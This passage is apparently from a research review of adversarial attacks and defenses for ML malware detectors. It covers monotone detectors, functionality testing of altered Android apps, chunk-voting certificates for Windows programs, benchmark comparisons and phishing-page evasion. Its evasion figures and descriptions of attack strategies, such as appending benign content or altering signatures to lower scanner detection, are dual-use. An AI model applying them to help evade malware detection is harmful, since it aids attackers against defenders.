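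This protection depended heavily on the defender knowing which edits were possible. In another experiment, detectors trained against REPLICANT when it could use half of the available edits. An attacker limited to the same half evaded them 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set evaded them 91.3% of the time. In the min-max problem, this means the defender had trained on too small a set S(x).

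Routine updates can also undo the training. Detectors need regular retraining as apps change, and in this study they received 400 newly labeled apps a month. Over three years, hardened detectors retrained only on unmodified apps had an average evasion rate of 19.4%. Adding attacked samples to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy on unmodified apps as ordinary retraining. But the attacker's strategy stayed fixed, so an attacker who adapted to each update would probably have done better.

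### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

A monotone detector does not depend on guessing the attacker's edits, as long as they only add features. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to keep this guarantee while losing less accuracy. Earlier monotone networks avoid negative weights in every layer. When Herzog and colleagues avoided them only in the last layer of an existing network, a white-box attack still evaded it every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

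Their detector, MalSets, restricts only the last step but changes how the model combines features:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into 200 values. This network can have negative weights, because it processes each feature separately.
2. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest value among all the app's features. An added feature can raise this maximum or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.
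3. The detector adds up the 200 maximums with positive weights to get the score.

The score therefore never falls when an attacker adds features. The text encoder also lets MalSets use features absent from the training data, which a detector with a fixed list of features ignores. Of the distinct features in the test period, 85% had never appeared in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues used a dataset of 224,965 Google Play apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly and tested them on apps from the 30 months to December 2024.

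| Type of detector | F1 without the constraint | F1 when monotone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 0.305 | 0.236 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 0.375 | 0.131 | 65% |
| MalSets | 0.481 | 0.384 | 20% |

These scores are much lower than those in the 2020 challenge, but the two tests are not comparable because only about a tenth of these apps were malicious and the detectors had to handle years of change. MalSets lost only slightly less of its score than the linear detector. It leads the other monotone detectors mostly because it started with a better model.

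Using every feature also reduces a problem that all monotone detectors have. If a benign app has all the features of a malicious one, the detector cannot flag the malware without flagging the benign app too. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features and 3% when it uses every feature.

None of five additive attacks evaded MalSets, as the proof requires, even when they could insert up to 100 pieces of benign code. The strongest attack evaded the unconstrained version 96.5% of the time. In another test, attackers altered all the malware, and the detectors were retrained on some of the altered samples. The unconstrained version's F1 score fell from 0.481 to 0.367, and to 0.303 when the attackers also tried to keep their samples out of the retraining data. MalSets stayed at 0.384, which was below the unconstrained version's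 score without an attack but above its scores under attack.

An attacker could still poison MalSets by adding malicious features to benign apps that the detector later learns from. Attackers can also remove or disguise features of real malware, but Herzog and colleagues did not test such attacks.

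## What changes when the attacker must produce a working file?

Studies that built real files, instead of changing only feature vectors, often did little to check that the files still worked. *DroidBreaker* (June 2026) reviewed ten earlier problem-space attacks on Android detectors. None included a test comparing the system functions an app called before and after the change.

### Do the altered apps still do harm?

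Most of the earlier studies relied on smoke tests, which check that an altered app installs and perhaps that it starts. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even if the alteration has broken that code.

The stricter test in *DroidBreaker* runs the original app and the altered one on a real phone, because some malware behaves differently in an emulator. A program works through each app's screens in the same order, while other tools log errors and calls to security-relevant API functions. The altered app passes if it causes no fatal error, runs none of the inserted API calls, and calls every monitored function that the original called.

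The researchers applied this test to their own attack and to three earlier ones: ADE, AdvDroidZero (a black-box attack), and one by Pierazzi and colleagues. They ran the last two checks on smaller samples because each pair of apps took several minutes to check.

| Attack | Passed smoke test | Also ran without fatal errors | Also made the original's API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
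| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original code from Pierazzi and colleagues built only 4 of 100 apps when attacking Drebin. Part of the problem was incompatible versions of Android's build tools, on which the attack depended heavily. But some apps still failed after both repairs, because the inserted code affected which functions they called. (The paper's table gives 32 passes, but its text gives 38.) ADE could not build any of the new apps, so its row covers apps that its own developers had released.

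The earlier attack also produced more side-effect features than it had allowed for. Against Drebin, its repaired version accounted for 5 changed features per app on average but changed about 21, because the inserted code brought supporting code with it. DroidBreaker makes smaller edits and predicts which features each will switch on or off. For Drebin, this prediction took only simple text matching, although Pierazzi and colleagues had considered it generally infeasible.

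With full knowledge of the detector, DroidBreaker evaded both standard Drebin and the hardened version by Demontis and colleagues on all 100 test apps. It changed an average of 1.0 features to evade standard Drebin and 6.2 to evade the hardened version, which spreads its weights more evenly.

In the black-box tests, the attacker could submit up to 40 versions of each app and see the detector's score. On apps from 2018, AdvDroidZero evaded four detectors between 70% and 93% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for the share of its modified apps that still worked, the range fell to 40–53%. DroidBreaker's range was 94–100% before the adjustment and 86–92% after. On apps from 2020 to 2022, the researchers tested both attacks on three detectors, and the adjusted ranges were 17–19% for AdvDroidZero and 78–88% for DroidBreaker.

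DroidBreaker also reduced detection by commercial scanners. On VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 of them, the average share that flagged a malicious app fell from 27% to 13%. Changing only the app's digital signature lowered the share to 22%.

These figures have limits too. Each app ran for four minutes, so the test could miss malicious behavior that starts later. The test also checks which functions an app calls, but not whether the calls achieve the same result. DroidBreaker does not enforce two of the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing. The researchers argue that no machine-learning malware detector yet does the cleaning that the preprocessing condition assumes.

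### Voting on chunks of a Windows program

Attackers can easily add material in some places in a Windows program. For example, Windows ignores bytes appended to the end of a program when loading it, but a detector such as MalConv may read them. A monotone classifier resists added features, but this idea has worked less well on raw bytes. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 88.36% accuracy for a version of MalConv without negative weights in its last layer, and notes that some attacks still evade it.

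Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, took a different approach at AISec. They limited how much of the verdict any one part of the file can influence:

1. During training, the network sees only one randomly chosen chunk of consecutive bytes from each file, and learns to predict the whole file's label from it.
2. To judge a new file, the detector cuts it into chunks of equal size that do not overlap, and the network labels each chunk separately.
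3. The label with the most votes becomes the verdict.

The method adapts "(de)randomized smoothing", a defense for image classifiers. Ordinary randomized smoothing takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of a file, so its guarantees hold only with high probability, whereas this detector can count every vote exactly.

The count provides a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no change within stated limits can alter the verdict on a given file. Suppose a file has 100 full chunks, with 70 malicious votes and 30 benign. If an attacker overwrites 19 chunks, at worst 19 malicious votes become benign, which leaves 51 to 49. If the attacker appends 39 chunks, at worst they add 39 benign votes, which leaves 70 to 69. In both cases the verdict remains malicious, whatever bytes the attacker chooses.

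Overwriting a chunk can reduce the defender's lead by two votes, because a vote can switch sides. Appending a chunk can reduce it by only one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024), which extends the AISec paper, resolves ties as malicious. Under that rule, the example file is still classified as malicious after up to 20 chunks are overwritten or 40 are appended.

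An attacker's patch may not line up with the chunks. With chunks of z bytes, a patch of p bytes can touch up to

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where ⌈p/z⌉ is p/z rounded up to a whole number. A patch exactly as long as one chunk can straddle two, for instance. If n_m chunks vote malicious and n_b vote benign, the verdict is safe from any single patch of this size when

n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

With 512-byte chunks, the example file is 51,200 bytes long, and the formula certifies it against any single patch of up to 9,728 bytes.

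For appended content, the published condition, n_m ≥ n_b + Δ, is one vote too lenient when the new content shares a chunk with original bytes. Suppose a file has two chunks that both vote malicious, and the second is one byte short of full. Appending 512 bytes fills the second chunk and starts a third. Both may now vote benign, in which case the file is classified as benign by 2 votes to 1, even though its original 2-to-0 vote met the condition for certification with Δ = 2. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 fixes this, though the correction matters little for files with many chunks.

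### How large an edit the certificate covers

Both papers used BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. The figures here come from the 2024 extension, which kept the 77,102 files of at most 1 megabyte and tested on the most recent ones. MalConv's accuracy on unmodified files was 96.96% without the defense and 96.06% with 512-byte chunks. The accuracy of another network, AvastConv, fell from 98.69% to 96.24%.

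Certified accuracy is the share of files that the detector labels correctly and whose verdict no edit of the given size can change. For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, it was as follows:

| Size of edit, relative to the original file | Overwritten bytes | Inserted or appended bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
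| 80% | – | 65.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

Inserting a given amount of content does about as much damage as overwriting half that amount, as expected from the vote count. Even if every chunk of a file is classified as malicious, the file can't be certified against an attacker who can overwrite half of it or double its length.

These edits are much larger than those randomized smoothing can certify. Gibert and colleagues cite an earlier method, RS-Del, which randomly deletes bytes and achieved 91% certified accuracy against edits of up to 128 bytes.

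Another attack on the detectors used 500 malicious programs and a search that tried many versions of the added content. The table shows how often MalConv still detected the altered files.

| Attack | No defense | Chunk voting | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in unused gaps | 85.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
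| Sections from benign programs | 26.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Space added between sections | 22.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All of these combined | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The combined attack should have been at least as strong as any of its parts, but undefended MalConv detected more of the files it produced than of those produced by two of the simpler attacks. The search was therefore far from finding the worst case, so the last column is more informative than the tests, apart from the small correction above.

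The certificate depends on how many chunks an edit touches, not how many bytes it changes. In the example, changing one byte in each of 21 malicious chunks could turn the vote to 49–51. The certificate gives little protection against small edits scattered through a file, and none against a tool that compresses or encrypts the whole program. Small files are also hard to certify. A 10,000-byte file has only three chunks of up to 4,096 bytes, and a single patch across a boundary can change two of them.

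The AISec version had a different problem with inserted content. If an attacker inserts one byte near the start of a file, every later byte shifts by one position, and nearly every chunk changes. To limit this, the extension pads the headers and each section with zeros until they fill a whole number of chunks. Content inserted between sections, at the end of a section or in a new section then stays out of the other sections' chunks. Content inserted in the middle of a section still shifts the rest of that section.

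An attacker can also get around the defense by adding as much benign-looking content as the original file contains, so that the benign chunks outvote the malicious ones. Gibert and colleagues found that detection fell significantly when they tried this. A similar problem could arise without an evasion attack, when someone hides a small malicious component in a large legitimate program.

Saha and colleagues developed a closely related defense at about the same time. Their detector also takes a vote over separate windows of the file, but it fixes the number of windows instead of their size. It gives guarantees against a contiguous block of adversarial bytes. They report only marginal losses of accuracy and some resistance to nine attacks, including white-box ones.

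### How Windows detectors compare in 2026

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each uses its own data and attacks. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 static detectors on the same collection of about 750,000 Windows programs from 2017 or earlier, setting aside a fifth for validation and testing. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on four measures and averaged the scores. "Later files" is the average F1 score on programs from 2019 to 2022, and "robustness" combines detection rates under attacks that alter from a few bytes to several megabytes.

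| Detector | Average | F1 at deployment | Later files | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, fixed-size chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| MalConv, 12 windows as in DRSM | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MalConv, fixed-size chunks | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
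| MalConv, random deletion | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The winner adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its inputs are features that experts designed in 2018, such as header fields, imported functions and byte statistics, rather than raw bytes. MalConv matched the winner's F1 score at deployment but did much worse on later files and under attack.

Chunk voting made both BBDnn and MalConv less robust on this measure, which seems to contradict the results on BODMAS, but the tests differed. Some attacks in EXE-Bench inserted megabytes of content from benign programs, which can exceed the size that a certificate covers. The fixed-size chunks were also larger (for example, 32,768 bytes). The robustness score pools attacks of all sizes, so it does not show how the detectors performed within their certified limits, only that an attacker who can add enough content need not stay within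 them.

If anything, the comparison favored the certified detectors. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power, so Ponte and colleagues reused files they had optimized against other models. BBDnn may also have had an advantage, because it reads only roughly the first 100 kilobytes of a file and some of the inserted content probably fell outside that range.

EXE-Bench's overall ranking depends on how much weight a user gives to speed. If speed were left out, the version of BBDnn that uses random deletion would move from 22nd place to 4th. EXE-Bench also leaves out adversarial training because it takes too much computing time. The fastest method the researchers considered took 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 files.

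### Several detectors in sequence

Commercial antivirus products usually combine several methods, but vendors disclose few details. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built such a system to study it as a whole. It first checks a file against 236 signatures of known malware and a list of known benign files. Boosted decision trees then classify the remaining files by their contents. In the last stage, an emulator runs the program and a neural network classifies it by its behavior.

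Emulation takes about 8 seconds per file, so the main design choice is which files to emulate. The standard version emulates every file that the first two stages do not flag, including nearly all benign ones, which takes at least 4 seconds per file on average. The alternative is to emulate only files for which the decision trees give uncertain predictions. For example, the system can accept a file as benign if its estimated probability of being malware is below about 4%, flag it if the probability is above 96%, and emulate the rest. The version that was fastest to train used these thresholds and still detected about 96% of malware with about 1% false alarms. It classified files roughly ten times faster than the standard version.

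These savings made the system easier to evade. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious programs under four assumptions about the attacker, who knew nothing about the system, only the signatures, only the decision trees, or both. The standard version was the most robust in almost every case. In the version with the widest thresholds, a program that got a low enough score from the decision trees never reached the emulator. That version's behavioral model had trained on only 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, so it was much weaker and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

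Signatures were a surprisingly important defense. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them, partly because material copied from other programs sometimes matched a signature by accident. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, the signatures stopped about 25% of attacks.

Attacks also slowed the system down even when they failed, because larger files take longer to process and more of them reached the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could exploit this to overload the system. Their robustness results are probably optimistic, since they did not attack the behavioral model or optimize attacks against the complete system.

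### Phishing pages

Attackers can make the same kind of function-preserving change to other structured files. In *Raze to the Ground* (AISec 2023), Montaruli and colleagues attacked detectors of phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords and other data. A web page's HTML can change in many ways while the page looks and works the same, much as a Windows program can carry extra bytes that never run. The researchers searched for combinations of such changes using only the detectors' responses, and needed at most 30 queries to defeat the detectors.
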